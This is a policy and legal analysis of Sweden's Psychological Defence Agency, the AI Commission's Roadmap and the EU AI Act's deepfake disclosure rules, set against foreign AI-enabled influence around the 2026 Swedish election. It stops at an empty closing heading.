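# Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency and the Swedish and EU rules on synthetic media

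## The agency's task of countering malign information influence, and its limits

The Swedish Psychological Defence Agency (Myndigheten för psykologiskt försvar, MPF) is a civilian state agency that looks for and analyses foreign attempts to manipulate opinion in Sweden, and helps the targets respond. It opened in January 2022 and works from Karlstad and Solna. More and more of the material relevant to its work is synthetic media, meaning text, images, audio or video generated or altered with AI.

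Other bodies make rules and proposals about the same material. Sweden's AI Commission, which the government appointed to advise on AI policy, reported in November 2024. The EU's AI Act requires disclosure of deepfakes, roughly AI-made images, sound or video that would pass for real, and the EU's Digital Services Act puts duties on online platforms. The agency supervises neither law. How far it can use them depends first on its own mandate, which covers a wide range of subjects but gives it little power.

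### Founding and ordinance

*Nationell strategi för psykologiskt försvar*, the national strategy published by the Ministry of Defence (Försvarsdepartementet) in July 2026, traces psychological defence to the 1950s, when the state prepared to protect the population, and soldiers in particular, from Soviet propaganda in a new world war. The work dwindled after the Cold War. From 2016 the civil contingencies agency, MSB, was responsible for identifying and countering information influence within its own field, and in August 2018 the government appointed an inquiry to propose a dedicated body. In a directive of March 2021, *Inrättande av Myndigheten för psykologiskt försvar* (2021), the government justified creating the agency on the grounds that security had deteriorated over time and Sweden needed a psychological defence suited to present conditions.

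Swedish lawmaking usually starts with an official inquiry, in which an investigator or committee appointed by the government studies a question and proposes rules under written terms of reference. The inquiry's report is published in a numbered series, SOU. The government then invites agencies and organisations to send written comments, called consultation replies (remissvar), which it considers but need not follow. After that, it puts a bill to parliament or, if the matter is within its own powers, issues an ordinance. In this case the investigator, Anders Danielsson, delivered Psykförsvarsutredningen's *En ny myndighet för att stärka det psykologiska försvaret* (2020) in May 2020. The Swedish Defence Research Agency, in FOI's *Remissvar gällande betänkandet En ny myndighet för att stärka det psykologiska försvaret* (2020), supported the idea of a new agency but wanted several of the proposals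 investigated further.

In October 2021, the government issued the agency's governing ordinance, number 2021:936, *Förordning med instruktion för Myndigheten för psykologiskt försvar* (2021). Under it, the agency leads the work of coordinating Sweden's psychological defence. It must identify and analyse malign information influence "and other misleading information" directed at Sweden or Swedish interests, and be able to support others in countering it. It must also train people, run exercises, commission research, and report to the government without delay anything that may matter for national security. It may help media companies only as far as they ask for help. An amendment, *Förordning om ändring i förordningen (2021:936)* (2025), also requires the agency to take part in the authorities' joint work to protect elections from 1 December 2025.

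The ordinance does not let the agency order a post taken down, demand data from a platform, block a site or fine anyone. "Support" means analysis and advice. According to its annual report, *Årsredovisning 2025* (2026), the agency gave such support about 20 times in 2025, sometimes at an authority's request and sometimes after its own analysts had spotted something and made contact first. The agency also sent the government 37 written reports. It had 86 employees at the end of that year and total costs of SEK 172.4 million. State appropriations covered SEK 167.2 million of those costs, up from SEK 135.5 million two years earlier.

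Coercive powers over platforms and AI companies come from EU law. The AI Act and the Digital Services Act are EU regulations, which bind companies, individuals and authorities in every member state without national parliaments having to pass them into law. Sweden still needs national legislation because each state chooses most of the supervisors, and a Swedish authority cannot inspect or fine without a legal basis. National rules therefore name the authority, give it powers, and set out penalties and the rules for appeals. The Swedish Post and Telecom Authority (PTS) is the national coordinator for the Digital Services Act, while supervision of the largest platforms takes place mainly at EU level, as Försvarsdepartementet notes.

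### What counts as malign information influence

According to its annual report, the agency uses the term malign information influence (otillbörlig informationspåverkan) only when a foreign actor, either a state or a non-state group, is behind the activity and intends to do harm or to influence Swedes' perceptions, decisions and behaviour. The agency's election guide, *The 2026 election*, adds that the influence must be deliberately misleading, aim to undermine open debate, and disrupt and weaken the functioning of society. Although the last criterion literally requires an effect, it presumably also covers campaigns that fail, since the agency defines malign information influence as an attempt.

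Three related terms overlap with malign information influence. Disinformation commonly means false or misleading content that someone spreads to deceive. The agency treats it as one means of malign information influence, but a Swede with no foreign ties can spread disinformation too. Misinformation is false content that people pass on because they believe it. Synthetic media refers only to how someone made the material, so the term covers a municipality's AI-generated poster but not a letter that a foreign intelligence officer forges by hand.

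Lawful domestic opinion is the hardest to distinguish from malign information influence, since it too can be wrong, angry and divisive. In slides from May 2023, the agency reminded its audience to distinguish information influence from opinion-making. The slides dealt with the LVU campaign, which claimed that social services abduct Muslim children and is named after the Swedish law on taking children into care. Swedish authorities do take children into care, and parents in Sweden who protest against such decisions are exercising a right, even when foreign accounts exploit their protests.

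Suppose foreign accounts under false names spread a true story about a failure at a Swedish hospital. Whether this meets the agency's definition of malign information influence depends on what has to be misleading. In *Information influence and elections*, the agency requires that "the information" mislead, which would exclude an accurate story. In its election guide, the agency applies the same criterion to "the information influence", which it contrasts with open and transparent communication, so a false identity could be enough. The second reading fits the agency's practice better. Its analysts ask, among other things, whether an actor behaves inauthentically, and Krisinformation.se, the state's emergency information site, explains undue influence in *Psychological defence* as not being clear about who you are and what you really want. The hospital story therefore meets the definition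 if the people behind the accounts intend to do damage with it.

The agency's task does not cover a deepfake that a Swede makes on his own initiative, such as one showing a party leader falsely confessing to fraud, because no foreign actor is behind it. The deepfake may deceive as many voters as a Russian forgery would, and it may be criminal defamation, but any remedy lies with the courts, the platform or whoever enforces the AI Act.

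If the forgery is Russian and a Swede shares it believing it to be genuine, the agency has to treat the two acts separately. Making and planting the video is malign information influence. Sharing it in good faith is misinformation, but also a contribution to Swedish debate. The agency can analyse the video, report it to the government and alert the party leader, but it can only offer the person who shared it the advice it gives everyone, which is to think twice before sharing. Such cases may well become the norm. In its assessment before the election, the agency warned that AI-generated images and videos can spread organically and reach very many people without coordinated networks or botnets (groups of automated accounts). Most of the visible senders would then be ordinary users.

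### The free-expression objection

A state body that decides what is misleading and disruptive could come to grade opinions. Even without deleting anything, it can discredit Swedes by hinting that a view they hold is part of a foreign operation. In its consultation reply on the inquiry's proposal, the Royal Swedish Academy of War Sciences (Kungliga Krigsvetenskapsakademien) counted this among the most sensitive areas for the authority responsible, given Sweden's far-reaching constitutional freedom of expression. Hanna Linderstål, who founded a Stockholm cybersecurity firm, said more bluntly in a New York Times article, *Sweden Is Not Staying Neutral in Russia’s Information War*, "The government can't control the truth if it's going to be a democracy."

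According to the same article, the agency's leaders replied that their mandate lets them address only foreign sources of disinformation, not content generated in Sweden. The agency's communications chief, Mikael Östlund, told Psykologtidningen, a magazine for psychologists, that the agency focused narrowly on foreign powers' disinformation campaigns aimed at harming Sweden.

The ordinance gives this reply less support than one would expect. It does not use the word "foreign", and its only stated limit on "other misleading information" is that the information be directed at Sweden or Swedish interests. The agency adds the words "by antagonistic foreign powers" when it paraphrases the passage in *Our mission*. The restriction to foreign actors comes from the agency's own definition and from the government's strategy, which describes the work as a response to such actors. The ordinance's wording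 would allow a later leadership to loosen that restriction without an amendment.

Other safeguards are more firmly established. The ordinance requires the agency to protect the free formation of opinion and provides for an oversight council of at most ten members. The government wanted the council's composition to reflect the need for insight into how the agency's work affects free expression and free media. The council can examine this work but does not direct it. The strongest safeguard is that the agency has no coercive power, so an analyst who misjudges a post cannot have it removed.

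AI also makes a foreign-only rule harder to apply. Analysts have to examine a message to find out who is behind it, so some of the messages they examine will be Swedish. The old clues to origin are also becoming less reliable. Language models write fluent Swedish, so analysts can no longer rely on clumsy phrasing to identify a foreign sender, and when users pass a video to one another, there is no botnet to trace. A message's viewpoint is a poor guide too, because the Psychological Defence Agency observes that a single actor often promotes contradictory messages to inflame both sides.

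Analysts who wait for proof of origin will leave some foreign forgeries unlabelled until after the vote. If they instead infer origin from the theme or a resemblance to Russian messaging, they will sooner or later describe a Swede's own opinion as a foreign operation. That mistake has consequences even if nothing is removed, because the agency shares most of its reports to the government with intelligence and civil defence authorities.

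The government's response is to pool knowledge. On 28 July 2026, it tasked the agency with helping to carry out the new strategy, according to Regeringskansliet's *Uppdrag till Myndigheten för psykologiskt försvar* (2026). One assignment is to cooperate more closely with the Armed Forces, the Security Service and others, with particular attention to the growing use of AI. The strategy also calls for combining open sources with intelligence material. This should make attribution more accurate, though outsiders will find it harder to check. The agency's reply to its critics is sound about removal and punishment, because the agency cannot remove anyone's content or punish anyone, Swedish or foreign. The reply is much weaker as an assurance that the agency does not look at Swedish speech.

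### The threat assessments for the 2026 election

The general election of 13 September 2026 was the first since Sweden joined NATO. In an early assessment at a press conference in November 2025, the Prime Minister's Office (Statsrådsberedningen, 2025) said that Russia had interfered in several European elections over the previous year, that any Swedish voter could become a target, and that Sweden's resilience was generally good.

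Before the election, the agency was less worried about foreign influence than the public was. It named Russia as the main threat but judged that Sweden and its elections were "not currently a priority target" for Russian information influence. It reasoned that Russia chiefly wants to weaken support for Ukraine, and has less to gain from interfering in Sweden because there is broad agreement on that support there. The agency also saw far less influence directed at Sweden than in 2022 and 2023, the years of two major campaigns, but said the situation could change rapidly. Four days before the election, Euronews' *How Sweden is fighting AI bots and Russian influence at the polls* (2026) reported that 64 per cent of Swedish adults polled by the agency thought foreign attempts to influence the country that year were very or quite likely.

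The agency judged that AI had lowered the threshold for malign information influence. A single user can now quickly produce large amounts of credible material, and actors can tailor it to particular groups. In *AI and malign information influence*, the agency says to expect invented statements by political leaders, fake news sites that resemble established media, and false warnings during a crisis, among other forms. It adds that even without any forgery, people begin to suspect that genuine recordings are AI-made. Izvestia Ukraine's *Швеція готується протистояти спробам втручання штучного інтелекту у вибори* (2026) relates that shortly before the vote the agency reported about 1,200 fake accounts on X, partly run by AI. Even a country that is a low priority for Russia can therefore be targeted on this scale.

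The day after the election, the agency and the National Cyber Security Centre issued a joint statement. They concluded that there had been no major cyberattacks or foreign attempts at information influence, according to Digi.no's *Ingen store angrep mot valget i Sverige* (2026). Karin Lönnheden, the agency's operational chief, said, "We have not seen any extensive coordinated activity from actors that we follow." The Danish newspaper B.T. made a broader claim in its headline for *Svenske myndigheder* (2026), reporting "no sign" of foreign influence. Lönnheden's statement does not rule out small operations, activity by actors the agency does not follow, or the uncoordinated spread of AI-made material that the agency had described before the vote.

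She was also speaking about the conduct of the election, and discussion of it continued afterwards. On 3 October the news agency TT reported, in Sweden Herald's *Swedish election fraud claims spread abroad, driven by anti-immigration accounts* (2026), that discussion of Sweden abroad since the vote had been largely about election fraud and driven by large accounts critical of immigration. If a foreign account holder sincerely believes a rumour about Swedish ballots, sharing it is misinformation. To call it malign information influence, the agency would have to show that someone abroad set out to deceive.

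## The AI Commission's recommendations on resilience and what the government did with them

The agency cannot make anyone label or remove anything, so much of its work is making people harder to deceive. The AI Commission's recommendations take a similar approach. In December 2023 the government asked the Commission for measures to strengthen the development and use of AI in Sweden sustainably and safely. Carl-Henric Svanberg, a former chair of Volvo, led it, and its ten other members included professors, IT directors and an information security specialist. The Commission had until July 2025 but delivered its report, the Roadmap (AI Commission, 2024), in November 2024 because its members thought the political decisions could not wait. In February 2025 it added the impact assessment that Swedish rules require of official inquiries, and the two texts make up SOU 2025:12.

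The Roadmap contains 75 proposals costing about SEK 16.7 billion over ten years, of which the security chapter accounts for SEK 850 million, or 5 per cent. Most of the rest would go to research, computing power, education and AI in the public sector. The Commission worried above all that Sweden was falling behind. Sweden had dropped from 17th to 25th place in the Global AI Index in a year, partly because the index had changed its method, and ranked 57th of 83 countries for political governance of AI.

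### Disinformation and EU rules in the Roadmap

In its chapter on societal security, the AI Commission called disinformation one of the most obvious uses of AI for anyone who wants to harm or destabilise Sweden. Like the agency, it stressed how quickly AI can produce material and tailor it to its audience. This material can damage trust in the media and public institutions, and eventually weaken people's will to defend the country. The Commission thought the issue particularly relevant around general elections. It added in a single sentence that AI can also help to identify and address disinformation.

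Despite this diagnosis, the Roadmap makes no proposal on disinformation. The four proposals it lists under security cover digital sovereignty in essential services, research on AI and cybersecurity, emergency planning, and a new institute. To counter malicious use of AI in general, the Commission relied on knowledge, which it called "the first and perhaps most important line of defence". In the impact assessment, AI-kommissionen (2025) wrote that if people know little about AI, both they and society run a greater risk of suffering from its malicious use.

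The Commission's approach is to build resilience, using teaching, research and exercises to help people and institutions cope with false messages. Content regulation acts on the message or its path to the public, for instance through a duty to label it, remove it or limit its spread. None of the 75 proposals would introduce such a duty. In a box on American law, the Commission noted that California requires political advertisers to state whether they used AI to create images, and that Michigan and Washington have similar rules. It did not discuss whether Sweden should adopt them.

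In the chapter on international positions, the AI Commission accepted that common EU rules protect fundamental rights and spare companies from having to follow different national laws. But it mostly advised Swedish negotiators to seek restraint. It said EU regulation should not hamper European competitiveness without very strong reasons, should not burden companies unnecessarily, and should work the same way in every member state. The chapter covers the AI Act, data protection and data sharing, but not the Digital Services Act. Elsewhere in the Roadmap, the Commission complained that Meta had withheld a model from Europe and that Google had excluded the EU when it launched its Gemini AI.

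These arguments are about access to AI tools and have little bearing on whether someone who publishes a forged video of a party leader should have to label it. The Commission never compared resilience with content regulation, so the Roadmap is not a considered choice of one over the other.

### Proposals that touch the agency

The proposal closest to the agency's work is an Institute for AI Security near the Royal Institute of Technology (KTH) in Stockholm. (The Swedish word *säkerhet* means both "safety" and "security", and the English translation of the Roadmap uses both for the institute.) The institute would be an independent authority that researches the security risks of AI, publishes an annual report with recommendations, and writes guidelines for safe use. It would also have to point out when its research shows a risk is imaginary or exaggerated. The AI Commission wanted it to cooperate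 with similar institutes abroad and with the large AI companies, and to be able to host a laboratory for testing AI systems.

The institute would cost SEK 30 million a year, plus SEK 50 million for a research fund. The fund is a one-off sum, since the cost table gives SEK 80 million in the first year and SEK 30 million a year after that. It is separate from the SEK 50 million a year that the Commission wanted for AI and cybersecurity research at Cybercampus Sweden, a national research and training centre at KTH.

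The agency would sit on the institute's expert council with the Armed Forces, the Security Service, the signals intelligence agency FRA, the civil contingencies agency MSB, and people from universities and business. The council would identify new problems and opportunities and advise the institute and the government. A seat would let the agency argue for research on, for example, detecting synthetic Swedish speech, but it would not give the agency access to platforms' data or a say over what platforms publish.

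The Commission also wanted AI scenarios in national security exercises, and closer cooperation between authorities, companies and universities in responding to threats. It budgeted no money for this. It did not say whether a wave of forged videos would count among the "AI-related security incidents" it described. The Psychological Defence Agency could rehearse its response to such a wave without waiting for a decision, since its ordinance already requires it to run exercises.

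A third proposal was a task force in the Prime Minister's Office, chaired by a state secretary and costing SEK 35 million a year. The Commission had found that responsibility for AI was scattered across many ministries, with no effective central governance. The task force would follow developments in the EU, report on progress every year, and link politicians with the officials who carry out AI policy. After five years, the government would evaluate whether it was still needed. The agency would benefit only indirectly, because it would have one place to take problems that fall between ministries.

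The Commission proposed SEK 100 million a year for public education from 2025 to 2029, to be shared between PTS, the Swedish Agency for the Media, folk high schools (colleges for adult education) and study associations. Public libraries would get another SEK 100 million a year. The Commission acknowledged that the Psychological Defence Agency has a special responsibility for preparing the population, but did not list it as a recipient.

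### The agency's reply

The agency answered on 28 May 2025, in under two pages signed by its director-general, Magnus Hjort. According to Myndigheten för psykologiskt försvar's *Remissvar på SOU 2025:12 AI-kommissionens Färdplan för Sverige* (2025), it supported the following proposals:

- **The institute and the council seat.** The agency saw the institute as an important platform for cooperation on AI, and expected it to improve understanding of the technology and so strengthen resilience.
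- **The task force.** The agency expected more uniform implementation and better cooperation. It described the task force as a bridge from the Government Offices to business, the public sector and universities, whereas the Commission had mainly meant a bridge between politicians and their own officials.
- **Public education and centres of excellence.** The agency expected both to strengthen resilience. The centres are research environments for which the Commission wanted SEK 300 million a year.

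The agency concluded that AI's effect on psychological defence calls for a continuous combination of knowledge, awareness and "advanced technical solutions", but it did not specify the solutions. It raised no objections, asked for no money or powers, and did not mention labelling, platforms or EU rules.

The agency's silence on labelling and platforms is easy to explain, because authorities usually comment on the proposals in front of them and the Roadmap had none on either subject. But authorities can also use a consultation reply to point out what a report lacks, and few in Sweden were better placed to notice that the Roadmap described AI-made disinformation but proposed nothing specific against it. The omission of exercises is odder, because the Commission did propose AI scenarios, and exercises are part of the agency's job.

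### The Strategy, the action plan and later decisions

The government presented its AI Strategy, with an action plan, on 20 February 2026. It used the Roadmap as one of two starting points, according to Government Offices of Sweden's *Sweden’s AI Strategy* (2026). The government wrote that it took AI-generated disinformation seriously, including material that may improperly influence people's perceptions, behaviour and decisions, a phrase close to the agency's own definition of malign information influence. Its answer was media and information literacy, the ability to find, judge and question information. It wrote that this literacy prevents people from unknowingly spreading disinformation and makes them more resistant to malign influence. The Strategy does not cover labelling or platforms' duties. The government followed the AI Commission's position on EU rules and promised to work against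 regulation that inhibits innovation.

The Government Offices of Sweden's *Action plan for Sweden's AI Strategy* gives the Psychological Defence Agency nothing new. One measure restates the agency's task under the ordinance of 2021, which predates the AI Commission by two years. Under the next entry, the Agency for the Media gets an extra SEK 2 million a year from 2025 to 2028 to extend a literacy initiative that began in 2024. The Commission had wanted SEK 100 million a year for a wider group of bodies, so the two sums are not strictly comparable, but the increase is only about 20 öre per inhabitant a year.

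The plan does not include the Institute for AI Security, the task force or AI scenarios in exercises. It mentions "AI research institutes" under the Swedish Research Council, but these appear to be places for doctoral students within new clusters of excellence. The clusters, with at least SEK 100 million a year for AI, are a smaller version of the centres that the agency had supported. The plan lists the inquiry on adapting Swedish law to the AI Act under regulatory simplification instead of security.

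Instead of creating a task force, the government asked PTS and the Agency for Digital Government (Digg) to support the Strategy and report jointly every year from 2027 to 2030 (Regeringen, *Uppdrag till Myndigheten för digital förvaltning och Post- och telestyrelsen*, 2026). This is closer to what Netnod, an internet infrastructure operator, wanted when it argued in its consultation reply (2025) that expert authorities rather than political bodies should promote the use of AI. However, two agencies under the government have less standing than a state secretary to settle a dispute between ministries.

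Limited funding explains some of the gaps. The 2026 budget contained SEK 479 million for AI and data, as the industry association TechSverige noted in *A workshop, a factory and a bigger sandbox* (2025), while the Commission had asked for almost SEK 2.8 billion in the first year. The Commission had warned against adopting only some of its proposals, saying that they depend on one another and would achieve less separately.

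Later in 2026 the government gave out new assignments on AI and security, mainly on cyberattacks. On 9 July it put FRA's National Cyber Security Centre in charge of coordinating work against AI-driven cyber threats and made it the national contact point for companies that build advanced AI models, according to Regeringen's *Uppdrag till Försvarets radioanstalt att samordna och stärka samhällets arbete med cybersäkerhet* (2026). The Commission had intended contact with those companies to be one of the institute's tasks. The government sent copies of the decision to about fifteen authorities, but not to the Psychological Defence Agency. A September decision, Regeringen's *Uppdrag till Försvarets radioanstalt och Försvarsmakten* (2026), started work on using AI in national cyber defence. The Psychological Defence Agency's own assignment of 28 July also mentions AI, but it belongs to the strategy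 for psychological defence.

None of these decisions creates the institute or the task force, and it is uncertain whether the new government will. Ulf Kristersson presented that government, a coalition of the Moderates, the Centre Party, the Christian Democrats and the Liberals, on 4 December 2026. Cavling (2026) reported in *Nya näringsministern* the same day that the new enterprise minister, Elisabeth Thand Ringqvist, calls AI the government's most important issue alongside the climate. Work on an amending budget was still ahead. In their coalition agreement, *En samarbetsregering för tillväxt och välfärd* (Moderaterna, 2026), the four parties promise less bureaucracy and say that state limits on individuals must be necessary and proportionate. This suggests they have little desire for national rules on content.

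### How far resilience can go

Resilience makes particular sense against foreign influence. A Russian intelligence officer will not label a forgery because Swedish or EU law requires it, and Sweden can hardly fine him. Checking before sharing protects a voter whether the forger is Russian or Swedish, so nobody has to prove the forgery's origin first. Education also reaches Swedes who share forgeries in good faith, and it does not restrict lawful opinion.

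The case is weaker if resilience means that people can see or hear what is fake. The Agency for the Media commissioned a research review from the Swedish Defence Research Agency. The review, *AI-genererat innehåll och desinformation på sociala medier* (Voytiv and Svahn, 2026), found that users consistently struggle to tell synthetic content from genuine content, which in Voytiv and Svahn's view increases the risks of disinformation and of declining trust in journalism. They searched for academic studies and reports from June 2022 to June 2025 and got 2,316 hits before removing duplicates and irrelevant work.

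Most of the research is technical and often experimental, and much of it concerns Twitter/X. Voytiv and Svahn point to gaps in research on Nordic media and on how people behave in everyday settings. Someone scrolling through a feed is presumably less alert than a participant in an experiment, but can also see who posted a video and whether any newspaper has reported it. People could therefore be better or worse at recognising synthetic media in everyday life than in the studies. But the generators have improved since June 2025, so their output has probably not become easier to recognise.

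Literacy teaching can avoid this problem by training people to check the source instead of looking for odd hands or a strange voice. That is slower, and it depends on people taking part. The AI Commission reported that 60 per cent of Swedes aged 18 to 34 had used AI tools, but only 5 per cent of those aged 65 to 84. It hoped that study associations and similar bodies would reach the older group, but their courses are voluntary. Teaching can also make people doubt everything, including genuine recordings.

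If a convincing forged recording of a party leader appeared two days before an election, earlier exercises would help the agency, the party and the newsrooms respond quickly, and some voters would hesitate before sharing it. The institute's annual report would not help that weekend, but a detection method from its laboratory might. Nothing in the Roadmap or the Strategy would let the agency stop a platform from continuing to recommend the recording.

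Labels would also make it easier to check a source. A viewer who can see a reliable label does not need to be good at spotting fakes, so labelling would support the literacy that the government wants. Voytiv and Svahn found that labelling is central to the policy debate, as is the question of how to regulate AI without holding back innovation. Forgers will still leave the label off, and if people come to trust labels, an unlabelled forgery may seem more genuine. Literacy teaching would then have to cover how much people can infer from a missing label.

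## The AI Act's disclosure duties tested on foreign deepfakes

People can infer something from a missing label only if they know who had to add one. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act places disclosure duties on providers and deployers. Providers develop an AI system, or have one developed, and put it on the market or into service under their own name. Deployers use a system under their own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. A company that sells a video generator is a provider, and a newspaper that uses it is a deployer.

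The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) give the most detailed reading of Article 50. On 20 July 2026 the European Commission (2026) approved the content but put off formal adoption until the translations were ready. The guidelines have since been adopted, according to their web page, the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), which offers them in 23 languages, including Swedish. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what Article 50 means.

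### The duties one by one

Article 50(1) requires providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. The European Commission includes social media bots among these systems. The interaction must go both ways, so the duty covers an AI-run account that argues with voters in a comment thread, but probably not one that only posts. AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, should also disclose whom they are acting for, so a foreign influence operation that complied would reveal itself.

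Article 50(2) requires providers of systems that generate or alter images, audio, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable way, for instance with an invisible watermark, so that software can detect it. The duty does not apply to tools that only help with standard editing or leave the material substantially unchanged. It also covers providers of complete open-source systems, but not someone who publishes only an open-source model for others to build on.

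Under Article 50(4), deployers must disclose that AI generated or altered a deepfake, no later than when each person first sees or hears it. The label has to be visible or audible without special tools, so a deployer cannot rely on the provider's watermark. If the deepfake is part of an evidently artistic, satirical or fictional work, a more discreet disclosure that does not spoil the work is enough. The European Commission reads "evidently" strictly, and the ordinary rule applies to a video that both informs and entertains.

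Article 50(4) also requires deployers to disclose that AI generated or altered a text if they publish it to inform the public on matters of public interest, such as politics, public health or security. They are exempt if the text has gone through human review or editorial control and someone holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. The review must include fact-checking, not just a spell-check. A Swedish newspaper can easily meet these conditions, but a foreign operator who fills a copy of its website with invented articles cannot meet them by naming an editor, because the articles would not pass an honest fact-check.

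All these duties have exceptions for systems that the law authorises to detect or investigate crime. The remaining duty, in Article 50(3), concerns emotion recognition and biometric categorisation and has little to do with influence operations.

### What makes something a deepfake

The definition in Article 3(60) has several elements, and a forgery has to meet all of them.

- **AI-made or AI-altered image, audio or video.** This excludes text, and also forgeries made with ordinary editing software. A genuine clip of a minister with false subtitles typed in by hand is not a deepfake. The Digital Services Act's provision on marking such material has no similar limit.
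- **Resemblance.** The likeness must be considerable but need not be perfect.
- **Existing persons, objects, places, entities or events.** The European Commission includes anything that could plausibly exist. A synthetic nurse describing chaos at a Swedish hospital would therefore count even if no such nurse exists.
- **A false appearance of being authentic or truthful.** One of the two is enough. A synthetic video of a minister reading a speech she really gave is accurate but not authentic.

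The European Commission's reading of "existing" is convenient, since invented witnesses can deceive people as well as copied politicians can, but it stretches the word. A court that took "existing" literally could decide that the video of the nurse is not a deepfake, unless the hospital or the events in it were recognisable.

Whether material falsely appears authentic is an objective question, so the deployer need not have meant to deceive anyone. Material can qualify if it would mislead only part of its foreseeable audience, such as children or older people with little knowledge of AI. Colour correction and noise reduction normally make no difference to this assessment. An image of a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower would not qualify, because nobody would think it was real.

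Deepfakes and malign information influence overlap only partly, because the AI Act's definition of a deepfake requires neither a foreign actor nor an intention to harm or influence. For example, a Swedish company's unlabelled video of a synthetic chief executive can be a deepfake but fall outside the agency's remit.

### Dates, fines and the Code of Practice

The EU's simplification package, the AI Omnibus, delayed only one of the AI Act's transparency duties, machine-readable marking, and only for older systems. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), the package took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the transparency duties were due to apply. Providers of generators already on the market before 2 August had until 2 December to comply with the marking duty, as Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026)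 explains. The rest of Article 50 applied from 2 August.

During the Swedish election campaign, deployers had to label new deepfakes. The generators most people were using did not have to mark their output then, but they do now. Deepfakes made before 2 August need no label, even if they are still circulating.

A provider or deployer that breaks the rules risks a fine of up to €15 million or, for a company, 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is the lower of the two amounts.

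Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice, published on 10 June 2026. Six independent experts wrote it with contributions from more than 180 interested parties, according to Europeiska kommissionen's *Kommissionen offentliggör uppförandekod för märkning och etikettering av AI-genererat innehåll* (2026). Its two parts cover marking by providers and labelling by deployers. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) summarises the providers' part as requiring several layers of marking, which presumably makes the marking harder to remove completely.

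Reed Smith's *Transparency obligations for AI-generated content* (2026) reports that the European Commission and the AI Board, where the member states are represented, have since assessed the Code as adequate. Supervisors will therefore mainly check whether signatories follow the Code. A company that does not sign must demonstrate compliance another way and can expect more questions. This matters to firms that care about their standing with European regulators, but not to a covert influence operation.

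### A fake minister in three versions

Suppose a video uses an AI-generated face and voice to show Sweden's defence minister announcing that conscripts will be sent to fight in Ukraine. The minister never said so, but the setting looks like an ordinary press conference and nothing suggests a joke. The video is a deepfake, and who has to label it depends on who made it.

In the first version, the maker is a company outside the EU working for a foreign state. The Act covers deployers in other countries if the output is used in the EU. The European Commission limits this to cases where the deployer foresees such use, but includes posting a deepfake on the open internet among them. The company therefore has to label the video, and PTS could in principle take up the case. In practice, the company uses false names, has no assets in Sweden and would ruin the operation by complying. It might also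 have a legal defence, because Article 2(3) exempts AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. But it is doubtful that the exemption covers a hostile state's propaganda, and the company could hardly invoke it without admitting whom it works for.

The provider's duty to mark synthetic content is more useful in this version. If the contractor used a commercial generator, the video should carry a mark, and the agency's analysts could quickly establish that it is synthetic, though not who made it. But the contractor can try to remove the mark or build its own tool from an open model. If it builds its own tool, it also becomes a provider, and it will ignore the marking duty too.

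In the second version, a Swedish political party makes the video to attack the government. The exemption for personal use applies only to individuals, so the party is a deployer and must label the video. PTS, the supervisor, could identify the party, contact it and collect a fine. Calling the video satire would not help much, since it looks like news. If the party left the production to an advertising agency that decided for itself whether and how to use AI, the duty would fall on the agency instead.

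Even here Article 50 has two weaknesses. A case opened two days before an election is unlikely to end before the vote. Article 50 also requires only disclosure, so a party that clearly labels the video has complied, however unfair the content. Other laws, such as defamation law, still apply.

In the third version, a private person makes the video at home and posts it without earning anything from it. The European Commission's guidelines expressly list deepfakes that individuals make in a personal capacity and spread on social media as exempt, so nobody has to add a visible label. The company behind the generator must still mark the file, but most viewers will never check for the mark. A visible label is required if the person regularly earns money from such videos or makes them on behalf of an organisation.

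A court may reject this broad reading of "purely personal". In 2003 the Court of Justice ruled in the case of Bodil Lindqvist, a Swedish parish volunteer who had written about her colleagues on a website. It held that publishing personal data to an unlimited audience online fell outside data protection law's exemption for purely personal or household activities. The AI Act's exemption has similar wording, and a fake announcement about war addressed to the whole country is hardly more private than Lindqvist's website.

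In all three versions, people who only share the video have no duty under Article 50, because they did not use the AI system. Platforms that only distribute it have no such duty either, though the European Commission strongly encourages them to preserve marks and labels. The ordinary users who the agency expected would spread AI-made material therefore do not have to label it.

### Supervision in Sweden

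An official inquiry on adapting Swedish law to the AI Act reported on 6 October 2025, in SOU 2025:101. It proposed eleven market surveillance authorities, according to *Överlämning av utredningen om AI-förordningen* (Slottner, 2025). PTS would lead on Article 50, and the Swedish Authority for Privacy Protection (IMY) on the practices that Article 5 prohibits. The Psychological Defence Agency would get no supervisory role and, unlike the Security Service and the police, had no expert on the inquiry.

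The inquiry also proposed a supplementary act, to take effect on 2 August 2026, with powers of inspection, orders, reprimands and fines. Public authorities could be fined too, according to Setterwalls' *A brief update on Sweden’s adaptations to the AI Act* (2025). The Riksdag does not appear to have passed the act by early December 2026. Instead, the government appointed temporary national competent authorities on 4 June in *Uppdrag att vara nationella behöriga myndigheter enligt AI-förordningen* (Regeringen, 2026). PTS supervises Article 50 except for emotion recognition and biometric categorisation, which IMY supervises along with most of Article 5. The decision gives the Psychological Defence Agency no task. The appointments expire on 31 December 2026, which leaves the new government less than four weeks to extend or replace them.

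Naming PTS as supervisor does not by itself let it issue fines, so until parliament passes an act, PTS can give guidance and ask questions but probably cannot fine the party in the second version. The EU's AI Office, rather than PTS, will be the main supervisor of the best-known generators, because it supervises the marking where a company builds its system on its own general-purpose model.

Post- och telestyrelsen (PTS) questioned the inquiry's proposed two-year time limit for imposing certain fines in its *Remissvar Betänkandet Anpassningar till AI-förordningen* (2026), since supervisors may not discover a breach that soon. Integritetsskyddsmyndigheten (IMY) asked for five years in its *Yttrande över Anpassningar till AI-förordningen* (2026). A longer limit would suit influence cases, where it can take a long time to find out who was behind a video.

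Sweden's constitution is a harder problem, because the Freedom of the Press Act and the Fundamental Law on Freedom of Expression restrict what authorities may do to protected media, which can include websites. The inquiry exempted protected databases from the power to have online content removed or restricted. The Agency for the Media (Mediemyndigheten) supported that exemption, but in its *Yttrande över betänkandet Anpassningar till AI-förordningen* (2026) it opposed applying all the other powers to these databases, because inspections and demands for information could expose journalists' sources. It also found no adequate analysis of how the AI Act affects protected media. If the fake minister appeared on a protected Swedish site, it would be unclear what PTS could do about it.

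### The agency's reply and its Article 5 argument

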